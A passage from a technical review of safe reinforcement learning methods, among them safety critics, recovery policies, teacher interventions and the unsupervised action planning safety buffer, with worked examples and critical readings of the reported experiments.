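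Both versions work with on-policy PPO and off-policy DDPG. In simulated tasks including Circle and Gather, they quickly brought the cost below the limit, while with adaptive penalties the cost hovered around it. DDPG usually learned faster, but PPO controlled the cost more tightly. Chow and colleagues used their own weight projection with PPO in place of CPO, so the comparison provides little evidence about CPO itself.

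They also trained a simulated robot to reach goals without hitting obstacles too hard. Every method finished above the limit, including both Lyapunov versions. They blame randomness in the task, errors in the networks' estimates, and a limit that may have been too strict. The guarantee assumes accurate cost estimates and a feasible starting policy, and a newly initialised network may provide neither.

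The DDPG version with action correction later drove a real robot 500 metres through an office, avoiding furniture and people. This is good evidence about safety during testing, but the training took place in simulation.

### Conservative safety critics

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes only that the agent receives a signal when it has failed. A network called a *safety critic* estimates the probability that the agent will eventually fail if it takes a given action. The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out only if the estimated risk is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

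The threshold is the allowed failure rate minus the recent failure rate, multiplied by (1 − γ). With an allowed rate of 3%, a recent rate of 1% and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate is above 3%, the threshold is negative and no action can pass, so the agent always takes whichever of its 100 sampled actions appears safest.

Choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk is a poor defence when the critic is untrained. If 20 of the 100 candidate actions would be fatal and the critic's estimates are random, the agent picks a fatal action 20% of the time, as often as it would without a critic. The result can be even worse if the critic consistently underestimates the risk of one fatal action, because the agent will then tend to choose that action.

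Bharadhwaj and colleagues reduce this problem by training the critic to overestimate risk. They raise its estimates for actions the current policy proposes and lower them for actions in the stored data. Unfamiliar actions therefore look risky until the agent has evidence about them. The critic learns from a replay buffer, but the policy update is on-policy and, like CPO's, uses a cost limit and a trust region.

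The experiments covered five simulated tasks: two mazes with traps, two block-pushing tasks for a robot arm, and a walking task for a four-legged robot. Failure rates during training were up to 50% lower than with earlier methods, and rewards were similar or better. CPO also ended with a failure rate near zero, so the new method's advantage was mainly in safety during training.

The theory is less convincing. Overestimating risk lowers CPO's worst-case bound, but in the worst case the paper considers, with γ = 0.99 and a trust region of 0.01, the overestimate would have to be about 28 to guarantee the limit. The critic estimates probabilities, so its overestimate cannot exceed 1.

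In the experiments, the agents failed quite often at first, even with the allowed failure rate set to zero, which makes the threshold as strict as possible. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute these failures to the critic's errors early in training. Failures dropped quickly only after about 500 episodes of up to 500 steps each.

### Recovery RL

Drawing another action does not help if every action the policy is likely to propose is dangerous. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a second policy for this situation. A task policy is trained to maximize reward. When a safety critic rates its chosen action as too risky, a *recovery policy* takes over and acts only to lower the estimated risk. One version of the recovery policy chooses actions directly, while the other plans ahead with a learned model of the environment.

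The experiments trained the task policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. After an override, the training treated the action the task policy had proposed as if it had led to what happened next. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues avoid starting with an untrained critic by pretraining both the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations. These violations still have to happen, but they happen under controlled conditions. In one task, a robot must pull a red block out from among others without toppling any. The researchers produced violations by steering the arm towards the block and adding noise, and 363 of the dataset's 20,000 steps contained one.

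The main measure was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, after adding one to each. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in six simulated tasks, and three times higher on a surgical research robot. This ratio is a questionable measure of safety, since it gives the same score to 99 successes with no violations and 999 successes with nine violations.

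Without pretraining, performance on the block task was much worse. Stopping all updates to the critic and recovery policy after pretraining reduced performance far less. Most of the safety therefore came from what the agent learned before it started the task. Pretraining on 1,000 recorded steps was enough for good results.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The ranges cover both versions of the recovery policy, only one of which ran on the surgical robot.

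| Task | Violations with the recovery policy in control |
|---|---|
| Extracting a block | 95–98% |
| Extracting a block near a moving obstacle | 27–55% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 58–72% |
| Surgical robot avoiding obstacles | 0% |

Before every violation on the surgical robot, the critic failed to detect the danger. In the simpler block task, it nearly always detected the danger, but either too late or in situations the recovery policy could not handle. A better critic would help on the surgical robot, but the block task may also need a better recovery policy.

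### A teacher that resets the learner

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) assume that the designer already has a working override. A program called the teacher has a set of interventions. Each intervention has a list of trigger states and a controller that moves the learner from any of those states to a safe one. The learner is a PPO agent with an adaptive penalty. If the trigger states completely surround the unsafe states, the learner cannot reach an unsafe state, even on its first step.

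The learner could come to rely on being rescued, so the method limits how often the learner may trigger an intervention, and the penalty enforces that limit. The teacher also switches interventions as the learner improves. It finds a good sequence of interventions by training one learner after another and comparing their final performance.

One test was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground. The teacher could keep the spacecraft inside a narrow or a wide funnel above the pad. The table gives averages over ten learners.

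| Intervention | Failures during training | Successful test landings | Test failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |
| Narrow funnel | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| Wide funnel | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |

The narrow funnel made training safest but produced the most dangerous policy, because learners that stayed inside it never experienced much of what they later had to handle alone. Switching to the wide funnel removed most of the difference, though the finished policies still failed slightly more often than those trained without a teacher. If that remaining difference is real, training without a teacher would cause fewer failures overall only after about 47,000 flights.

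The same sequence worked for learners with noisy sensors. They averaged about 3 training failures, compared with 1,652 without a teacher. But *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) notes that the teacher has to be ready in advance and that the method addresses a less general problem than the usual constrained one.

### Prior knowledge and early mistakes

Methods that need less preparation generally offer less protection at the start.

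| Method | Learner in the experiments | Needed in advance | Protection when learning starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic fear | DQN, off-policy | A way to recognise catastrophes afterwards | None |
| Safety layer | DDPG, off-policy | A smooth safety reading and varied data | Good if one action can avert the danger |
| Lyapunov projection | PPO and DDPG | A feasible policy | Depends on the cost estimates |
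| Conservative safety critic | On-policy, with a replay buffer for the critic | A failure signal | Weak until the critic learns |
| Recovery RL | SAC, off-policy | Recorded violations | Depends on the recordings |
| Teacher | PPO, on-policy | Trigger states and reset controllers | Strong if the triggers cover all dangers |

Unsupervised action planning takes another approach, drawing its substitutes from a safety buffer of actions that worked before.

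A danger predictor can also wrongly flag safe actions. This error may last longer than a missed danger because the override prevents the agent from trying the action and finding out that it is safe, whereas a missed danger leads to an accident that provides data that can correct the predictor.

Excessive caution slowed learning in these experiments. Agents with conservative safety critics gained reward more slowly when the allowed failure rate was lower. In a second test by Turchetta and colleagues, learners had to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. When the teacher sent the learners back to the start each time they came within one square of a hole, they did not explore enough to reach the goal.

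## 2021: how unsupervised action planning works

*Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) compares its method to the way people in danger recall how they got out of a similar situation and do the same. The method runs alongside an on-policy algorithm such as PPO or TRPO, with or without a Lagrange multiplier.

### What the agent stores

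One of the two things the designer has to supply is a *risk signal*, which is 0 when the agent is safe, 1 when it has failed, and between 0 and 1 when failure is near. The signal can come from the lidar distance to the nearest obstacle for a driving robot, or from the block's tilt for an arm that pushes a tall block. A state counts as dangerous when its risk is 0.5 or more. The aim is to reduce failures, so values below 1 serve only as warnings and are not themselves minimised.

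The other is a set of *features*, a short description of the state that keeps only what matters for escaping. In the navigation tasks, the features are a grid map of the robot's surroundings. For a robot hand holding an egg, they are the contact forces, since the egg breaks at 20 newtons.

A *recovery action* takes the agent from a dangerous state to a safe one in a single step. The agent records each recovery action, but not its failures, in a *safety buffer*. Each record contains the features before the action, the action itself and the reward it earned. The agent keeps these records through every policy update.

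An action counts as a recovery if it brings the risk below the threshold, regardless of how far the risk falls. Lowering the risk from 0.51 to 0.49 is a recovery, but lowering it from 0.9 to 0.55 is not. Most recorded actions will therefore come from states just above the threshold, where one step is enough to get below it.

### Grouping similar states

An agent rarely meets exactly the same state twice, so it needs a way to find similar ones. Hsu and colleagues use *k-means clustering*, which divides N points into K groups. It looks for K centres that make this sum as small as possible:

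sum over all points of (distance from the point to its nearest centre)²

The algorithm starts with K guessed centres. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. For example, if the points are 1, 2, 9 and 10 and the centres start at 1 and 2, the first pass groups 2, 9 and 10 together, which moves the centres to 1 and 7. The point 2 is now closer to the first centre, so it changes groups, and the centres settle at 1.5 and 9.5.

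The method is "unsupervised" because nobody labels the groups. The result can depend on the starting guesses and the units. A force of up to 20 newtons will outweigh a position that varies by a fraction of a metre unless the designer rescales the values.

Hsu and colleagues set the number of clusters to the square root of the number of records. With 10,000 records, a lookup compares the current state with 100 cluster centres and then searches about 100 records, instead of all 10,000. Rebuilding the clusters takes far more work, about a million distance calculations per pass, but the agent does this between episodes, so it doesn't delay the robot's actions.

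### The algorithm

1. Pretrain the policy for a small number of epochs.
2. At each step, draw an action from the policy.
3. If the current risk is below 0.5, carry out that action.
4. Otherwise, find the cluster that matches the current features and list the actions stored in it.
5. If the policy's action is on the list, carry it out. If not, carry out the listed action with the highest stored reward.
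6. If the risk was 0.5 or more before the action and is below 0.5 afterwards, add a record to the safety buffer.
7. At the end of each episode, rebuild the clusters.
8. Once the batch is complete, apply the usual PPO or TRPO update, discard the batch but keep the safety buffer, and go back to step 2.

### One lookup

Suppose the robot has stored 100 recoveries in 10 clusters and is now close to a hazard, with a risk of 0.7. For simplicity, its only features are the distances to the nearest hazards ahead and on the left, 0.3 and 0.9 metres. The closest cluster centre is at (0.35, 0.85), a distance of 0.07, and the next closest is at (0.6, 0.5), a distance of 0.5. The robot uses the closest cluster, which contains 12 records covering three different actions.

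| Stored action | Highest stored reward | Risk afterwards (not stored) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | −0.2 | 0.10 |
| Turn right | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Veer left | 0.4 | 0.48 |

The policy proposes driving straight ahead. That action isn't on the list, so the robot veers left, which has the highest reward of the listed actions but leaves the risk barely below the threshold. Reversing would have lowered the risk by 0.60 instead of 0.22, but the lookup can't take this into account because the records don't include the risk after the action. If the policy had proposed reversing, the robot would have reversed, since the lookup compares rewards only when it needs a substitute.

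The method also stores the immediate reward rather than the return. The robot would therefore still veer left even if that led into a narrow gap where the risk rises to 0.9 on the next step, while reversing would open a clear route to the goal. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that a one-step recovery may not be enough in complex situations, and suggest storing short sequences of actions in future. At present, if a fast robot must brake for five steps to get out of danger, only the fifth step counts as a recovery and enters the buffer.

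Choosing the highest reward also favours lucky actions. An action that once earned 0.5 but usually earns nothing ranks above one that earned 0.4 every time. The algorithm never deletes a record, so an action that worked once and then failed nine times keeps its rank.

### Continuous actions

The test in step 5 is simple when the robot has only a few possible actions. With continuous actions, the policy will almost never propose exactly the same action twice, so the agent would override every action when in danger. Hsu and colleagues therefore divide the action space into a grid to find approximate matches. Presumably, two actions match if they fall in the same cell. They don't give the cell size.

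Suppose turning and pushing each range from −1 to 1, split into intervals of 0.5. A proposal of (0.30, −0.62) matches a stored action of (0.45, −0.90) because both fall in the cell where turning is between 0 and 0.5 and pushing is between −1 and −0.5. Actions on opposite sides of a boundary don't match, even if they are almost identical, such as turns of 0.49 and 0.51. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of controls. A robot hand with 20 joints and four intervals per joint has about 1.1 trillion cells, so its proposals would hardly ever match a stored action unless the cells were very coarse.

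A more serious side effect of the rule, taken literally, is that **the agent stops discovering new kinds of escape**. Once the buffer has clusters, every dangerous state belongs to one of them, so any action the agent takes in danger either matches a stored action or comes from the buffer. If the action succeeds, the new record repeats an action (or a grid cell) already in the buffer. Rebuilding the clusters can move actions between groups but cannot add new ones. A robot that had never escaped by reversing before its first lookup would never reverse out of danger afterwards. The variety of escapes therefore depends on the agent's earliest experience, presumably during pretraining, when nothing protects it.

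### When the policy did not choose the action

The basic policy gradient, from which PPO and TRPO derive, is the average of

A(s, a) × gradient of log π(a | s)

over actions that the policy itself chose. A lookup breaks this assumption whenever it substitutes another action. Hsu and colleagues apply the standard update and don't specify which action's probability enters it. Their pseudocode overwrites the proposed action with the substitute, which suggests the substitute, but an implementation could do either.

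In a dangerous state, for example, the policy might propose driving ahead 60% of the time, left 30% and right 10%. The buffer contains left and right, and left has the higher stored reward, so the robot goes left whenever the policy proposes driving ahead. In total, it goes left 90% of the time and right 10%. Left has a return of 1 and right a return of 2, so the average return is 1.1 and the advantages are −0.1 for left and +0.9 for right.

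The policy gives each action a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of the score. One gradient step of size 1 on the scores has these effects:

| Action used in the update | Ahead | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Proposed action | 58.5% | 30.2% | 11.3% |
| Substitute | 61.0% | 27.9% | 11.1% |

When the algorithm uses the substitute, it attributes every worse-than-expected result to left, although the policy chose left in only a third of those cases. The update lowers the score of left three times as much as it should and leaves the score of ahead unchanged, so the policy becomes more likely to propose the one action that would hit the hazard.

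The bias can also go the other way. If left leads to 2 and right to 1, updating on the substitute trains the policy to imitate the buffer, and the probability of ahead falls to 58.8%. Updating on the proposed action raises it to 61.4%, because proposing ahead now leads to a good result. That update is unbiased as long as the override stays on, but it would be bad training for a robot that later has to drive without one.

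The usual correction for data from a different distribution is to weight each sample by the action's probability under the policy, divided by how often the agent took it. For left, the weight is 0.3/0.9, or one third. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) shows that without the weights, the bias is at most proportional to the average total variation between the two distributions. In this state the total variation is 0.6. If only one step in twenty comes from such a state, and the distributions agree elsewhere, the average is 0.03. The overall error may then be small, but all of it occurs in the dangerous states. Weighting cannot fully correct it, because the robot never drives ahead in danger and there are no samples of that action to weight.

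With continuous actions, a few substitutes can dominate an update. If the policy is a normal distribution, an action's effect on the mean is proportional to its distance from the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a substitute 0.5 from the mean has five times the effect of an action one standard deviation away.

PPO compares each action's new probability with its recorded old one, so programmers can easily introduce an error by recording the probability of the wrong action. Suppose the program records 60%, the probability of the proposed action "ahead", but stores the action "left", which has a probability of 30%. The ratio of new to old probability is then 0.5 before any learning has taken place. If the advantage is negative, PPO's clipping removes the gradient for that sample.

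### Policy or environment?

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list four ways an agent can learn from a step in which its action was overridden. It can learn from the action it proposed, from that action with a penalty, from the action it executed, or from both the penalized action and the executed one. They expect learning from the executed action to suit off-policy algorithms better than on-policy ones, because the current policy did not choose that action.

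The choice depends on whether the override is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. If it is part of the environment, the policy's action is "ahead", the environment responds by moving the robot left, and the update uses the proposed action as usual. If it is part of the policy, the action is "left", but its true probability is 90%, not the 30% the network assigns to it. Differentiating that 90% gives exactly the same update as using the proposed action, with ahead at 58.5%. Both views are therefore sound, and the bias comes from mixing them, which happens when the update pairs the executed action with the network's own probability.

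*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar equivalence for overrides that choose the nearest safe action. It holds for policies that sample their actions and learn with a critic (a value network) that rates states, not actions. Under both views, the update uses the probability of the proposed action. The proof covers A2C, a simpler on-policy algorithm, but not PPO's modifications. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead recommends training the critic on the executed action. That advice makes sense for critics that rate actions, but PPO's critic rates only states.

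*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent trained with the override as part of its environment can reach the same return as the best perfectly safe policy. The proof assumes that the override prevents every failure, steps in only when necessary, never changes, and stays on after training. The safety buffer doesn't meet the first three conditions, because its substitutes can fail, it replaces good actions that aren't on the list, and its clusters change after every episode.

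The last of these is the easiest to improve. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains PPO on the probabilities of proposed actions and holds the override fixed during each policy update. Unsupervised action planning could similarly rebuild its clusters only between batches. FAITH also divides learning in a similar way, training the override on a large store of old experience and the task policy only on fresh data. PPO never learns from training runs that include steps chosen by a backup policy. In simulation, a humanoid robot with 29 joints walked with a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the return it earned without the override.

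### Giving the policy a reason to avoid overrides

An unbiased update can still teach the policy very little. In the example, proposing ahead and proposing left lead to the same movement, so they have the same advantage and the policy doesn't learn to prefer left. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. It should be worse with a lookup than with an override that picks the nearest safe action, because every proposal not on the list leads to the same substitute. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that aliasing can stop learning completely if it affects much of the action range early in training.

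The policy has even less to learn from when the override ignores its proposed action. If such an override counts as part of the policy, the executed action doesn't depend on the network. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) points out that policy-gradient methods typically get no gradient from those steps. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) makes the same objection to hard overrides, which give the agent little information about how to avoid another override.

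A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for each override, often proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 makes proposing ahead worse than proposing left, and one update lowers the probability of proposing ahead from 60% to 53.7%. Markgraf and colleagues tested such penalties with A2C on four tasks, with seven training runs each. The penalties clearly helped balance a pendulum and a quadrotor, and slightly helped manage a building's energy use. They slightly hurt performance in a navigation task where the best route runs close to the obstacles. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a distance penalty, but with an off-policy learner. It trains the policy on the proposed action and uses the executed one to learn how the environment behaves.

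### Ending the episode at the override

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, go further. Their method, SAILR, has a backup policy, for example one that brakes. It estimates the risk of each action as the probability that the agent will eventually fail if it takes that action and then hands control to the backup. SAILR overrides the action when

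risk of the proposed action − risk of the backup's action > η

where η is a small threshold. Comparing the two risks matters in states where the backup is likely to fail too. Suppose the proposed action has a risk of 0.62 and braking has a risk of 0.60. An override with a fixed ceiling of 0.1 would insist on braking, which hardly helps. With η at 0.05, SAILR lets the agent try its own action.

When an override happens, the backup takes control of the real robot, but PPO's training episode ends. The last entry in the data is the action the policy proposed, with a reward of −1. Every action PPO trains on is therefore one the policy proposed, so the bias never arises. In the three-action example, proposing ahead now has a return of −1, and one update cuts its probability from 60% to 39.3%. However, PPO learns nothing from what the robot does after the override.

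Wagener and colleagues also prove that the finished policy is safe without the override, within limits. Its probability of failure exceeds the backup's estimated risk by at most

(σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

Here σ allows for errors in the risk estimates, and ε is how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible return in the modified problem. At γ = 0.99, an η of 0.01 adds 1 to the bound, which makes it useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Returns can be as high as 100, and the policy's return must be within 0.1 of the best possible to keep ε from adding more than 10 percentage points to the bound, which PPO doesn't guarantee.

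The experiments tested SAILR on a version of the Circle task with a point robot, and on a two-legged runner that had to keep one part of its body within a certain height range. With PPO as the learner, SAILR had far fewer violations during training than CPO or an adaptive penalty, and on the runner its returns after training were similar to CPO's. One version for the runner used a simple rule based on predicted height. The rule prevented every violation during training, but the finished policy was consistently unsafe without it.

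Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably overrode every available action in some states. The policy then has no safe alternative to learn there, and it may learn to incur the −1 for the reward it earns on the way. A lookup in the safety buffer would avoid this problem because it never overrides the actions on its list, but an action needs only one past success to get on that list.

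## 2021: what the tests of unsupervised action planning found

Hsu and colleagues tested the safety buffer on six simulated tasks. In the three navigation tasks, the robot picks from a fixed set of actions, so the lookup can check for an exact match. The other three tasks have continuous actions, so the lookup relies on approximate matches within grid cells.

| Task | Actions | What the agent must do | What counts as failure |
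|---|---|---|---|
| Goal navigation | Discrete | Reach a goal position | Hitting a fixed trap |
| Push navigation | Discrete | Push a box to a goal position | Hitting a fixed trap |
| Survival navigation | Discrete | Stay clear of moving traps | Hitting a trap |
| Block | Continuous | Push an upright block to a goal with a robot arm | The block topples |
| Pen | Continuous | Turn a pen to a target position in a robot hand | The pen falls |
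| Egg | Continuous | Turn an egg in a robot hand | A contact force above 20 newtons |

The navigation tasks are adapted from Safety Gym, but they use discrete actions and count failures differently, so the results are not comparable with those of 2019. For the block and the pen, the features describe the object's height and vertical motion.

The six baselines were PPO, TRPO, versions of both with a Lagrange multiplier (PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian), CPO and intrinsic fear. Intrinsic fear ran on off-policy learners (DQN for discrete actions and DDPG for continuous ones), so its results also reflect the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. Hsu and colleagues added the buffer to PPO, TRPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

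### Failures during training

The table shows the total failures of each agent while it learned, scaled so that the worst agent on each task scores 1.

| Agent | Goal | Push | Survival | Block | Pen | Egg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PPO with buffer | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| TRPO | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
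| TRPO with buffer | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with buffer | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| CPO | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Intrinsic fear | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The label "PPO with buffer" is an inference. The original column heading is "PPO+Lag (Ours)", probably a misprint, because Hsu and colleagues describe three versions of their method and the other two have their own columns.

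Adding the buffer to TRPO cut failures by 44% (pen task) to 94% (survival task). Adding it to PPO-Lagrangian cut them by 59% in goal navigation and 86% in the block task, but only 20% in the survival and egg tasks, and not at all in the pen task.

The table also compares an override (the buffer) with an adaptive penalty (the multiplier). TRPO had fewer failures with the buffer on all six tasks, although the difference in goal navigation was tiny. PPO did better with the buffer on every task except the pen.

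The pen may be harder because one step is rarely enough to recover. Loosening the grip lowers the force on an egg almost at once, but keeping a sliding pen in the hand probably takes several coordinated movements.

A version with the buffer had the fewest failures on three tasks, intrinsic fear on two and CPO on one. But the safest method sometimes earned the lowest reward, as intrinsic fear did in goal navigation and CPO did in the pen task. Hsu and colleagues explain that intrinsic fear makes an agent too cautious because the agent learns to expect that danger always ends in failure.

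Hsu and colleagues averaged their learning curves over three seeds, and their tables have no error bars, so a gap such as 0.15 against 0.12 means little. The overall pattern is less likely to be luck, since the buffer reduced failures on all six tasks for both PPO and TRPO. If the buffer had no effect, this would happen by chance only one time in 64 for each algorithm.

The scaling also obscures the number of failures, since a score of 0.05 could mean five or five thousand. Hsu and colleagues don't state whether the totals include pretraining, when the agent has little or no protection.

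### Reward and remaining failures

PPO with the buffer earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on all six tasks, and Hsu and colleagues judge that it had the best trade-off between reward and failure. In the learning curves, it also had fewer failures early in training than the Lagrangian methods. This is expected because a lookup can change the very next action once the buffer has records.

The absolute failure rates, from a test of how many clusters PPO with the buffer needs, are less encouraging. N is the number of stored records. With 10,000 records, the tenth root of N gives two or three clusters instead of the usual 100. "Brute force" presumably means searching all the records. Each cell shows the reward, then the failure rate.

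| Task | Tenth root of N | Square root of N | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20.66; 0.56 | 28.44; 0.45 | 28.52; 0.47 |
| Push | 2.41; 0.38 | 2.93; 0.31 | 2.69; 0.30 |
| Survival | 1.06; 0.37 | 2.03; 0.31 | 1.73; 0.33 |
| Block | −0.41; 0.05 | −0.32; 0.10 | −0.39; 0.08 |
| Pen | −1.20; 0.37 | −0.87; 0.21 | −1.00; 0.24 |
| Egg | −1.91; 0.35 | −1.82; 0.25 | −1.84; 0.33 |

**The buffer made a very unsafe agent much safer, but even with the standard setting, its failure rate in goal navigation was 0.45.** Hsu and colleagues don't define this rate, but if it is the share of episodes with a failure, the robot crashed in nearly half of them.

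The test supports the idea of looking up similar situations. With two or three clusters, each list mixes recoveries from very different situations, and this setting had the lowest reward on all six tasks and the highest failure rate on five. With more clusters, the exact number mattered much less. In goal navigation, the failure rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.47 for all the other settings, including the cube root of N and N to the power of 0.8. Clustering therefore seems to save time without making the agent less safe.

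Hsu and colleagues also varied where danger begins. For the egg, a margin of 1 newton means the lookup starts at 19 newtons, just before the egg breaks at 20. On most tasks, a wider margin led to fewer failures. The block was an exception, because a wide margin did not isolate the moment when it started to tip. The researchers warn that too wide a margin can make the agent overcautious, but they don't discuss how much the wider margins reduced reward. On real hardware, a designer would have to find a good margin for each task, and each bad choice would cause accidents.

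### Did every agent get the same warning?

The risk signal was designed by hand for each task and rises before a failure. Hsu and colleagues do not state whether CPO and the Lagrangian agents received this graded signal as their cost, or a cost of 1 only when they failed. If those agents received a cost only at failure, some of the buffer's advantage may come from the earlier warning rather than from storing recoveries. Training PPO-Lagrangian on the graded signal, with and without the buffer, would separate the two effects.

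The cost limit is missing too. A limit above zero allows an agent some failures, so counting every failure penalises the agent even when it stays within the limit.

These gaps matter less for comparisons between plain PPO or TRPO and the same algorithm with the buffer, because plain PPO and TRPO don't use cost. The evidence that the buffer improves an agent with no other protection is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beats other safety methods.

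The results for testing safety are hard to interpret because Hsu and colleagues do not state whether the lookup stays active after training. If it does, the reported failure rates describe the policy and the buffer together, and the policy alone could be more dangerous. The 2020 teacher experiments showed how large this difference can be.

No independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. Later researchers developed related ideas, some storing dangerous experiences and others replacing single recovery actions with longer recoveries.

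### Remembering mistakes instead of escapes

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) presents ShieldPPO, a method that records each catastrophic action with the state in which it happened and blocks that action whenever the agent returns to the same state. For example, if a robot's policy drives ahead 60% of the time, left 30% and right 10%, and driving ahead is blocked, the robot goes left 75% of the time and right 25%.

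Every action that has not yet caused a catastrophe remains available, so the agent can still discover new escapes. The safety buffer tends to prevent such discoveries. However, the agent has to make each mistake once before that action is ruled out.

The tests used a small grid in which some squares occasionally turn to lava, with five runs per method. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and stepping into lava lost 1,000. ShieldPPO never repeated a mistake and was the only method that reliably found the best route. Plain PPO mostly learned to stand still, which Shperberg and colleagues attributed to it repeating the same heavily penalized mistakes. Ten agents reached the best policy about ten times faster when they shared one list than when they had separate lists.

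The grid suits this method unusually well. Shperberg and colleagues designed it so that experience with one lava square gives no information about another, which removes the main advantage of a neural network over a list. They also acknowledge that the method needs discrete states and a way to identify the action that caused each accident. That action may have come long before the crash, at the last moment the agent could have avoided it.

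In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) also use a memory of danger, but to change the cost instead of blocking actions. They found that the cost estimates of both CPO and PID control were consistently too low during training, compared with the true averages over 1,000 episodes.

Their explanation is that an agent trying to reduce cost favours actions whose cost it happens to underestimate. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9 even though neither estimate is biased.

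Their method, MICE, stores unsafe states and adds a cost for being near them. It finds the ten stored states closest to the current one and calculates

added cost = √(sum of ξ / (distance² + ξ)), with ξ = 0.001

If all ten are at a distance of 0.1, the added cost is 0.95. At a distance of 1, it is 0.1. The algorithm then rescales this cost and reduces its weight when the estimates become too high.

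MICE was tested on four Safety Gym tasks and four speed-limited robots, with six seeds and a cost limit of 25. It violated the limit less than the methods it was compared with, with similar or better returns, and the speed-limited robots stayed within the cost limit throughout training. Simply adding a fixed amount to every cost estimate lowered returns. Adding 5 also led to more violations than adding 3, so the benefit seems to depend on raising the right estimates.

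However, MICE stores unsafe states only from the previous round of training. This keeps the memory relevant to the current policy, but the agent can still forget older accidents.

### Recoveries that take several steps

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) stores target states rather than the short sequences of actions that Hsu and colleagues suggested. Each record pairs a state in which the robot needed help with a better state that it reached later in the same attempt. When the robot gets stuck again, the system finds the most similar record, and a separate policy steers towards the better state. The recovery can therefore take several steps and need not start from exactly the same position.

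The tests used a real robot arm on five tasks, such as inserting a memory module and folding a towel. Humans controlled 14.6% of steps, compared with 34.3% under a method that relied on a human operator, and the share was clearly lower on every task. Success rose from 81% to 88%, but with only 20 test attempts per task, this could be chance. The results show that retrieving past recoveries can work on real hardware. They provide little evidence about accidents in on-policy training, because the system steps in when progress stalls, not when danger is near, and the learner is off-policy.

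*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO to fine-tune robot-arm policies that have already learned their task from demonstrations. A learned model predicts whether the next few steps will end in a failure that needs human help. When it predicts one, a recovery policy takes over. Episodes with failures fell by an average of 43.6% in simulation, and failures fell by 73.1% on a real robot over 50 training episodes per task.

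Even so, the simulated agents failed in 879 to 3,393 episodes per million steps. The preparation also included 120 recovery demonstrations and at least 20,000 recorded steps from failed attempts for each simulated task.

Li and colleagues train PPO on the recovery actions as if the task policy had chosen them, which creates the bias described in the previous section. They argue that this helps because the policy learns from actions that are better than the risky ones they replaced, but that holds only if the recovery policy is usually right.

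A lookup cannot recognise an unfamiliar situation, because k-means assigns every state to its nearest cluster, however far away. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) addresses the same weakness in learned danger predictors. Its recovery policy takes over when the predicted risk is high or when the prediction is based on too little evidence. In two simulated tasks and a real USB insertion task, this reduced unsafe events by 13.4% to 57.1% compared with earlier recovery-based methods. The learner is off-policy, and the method does not guarantee zero violations.

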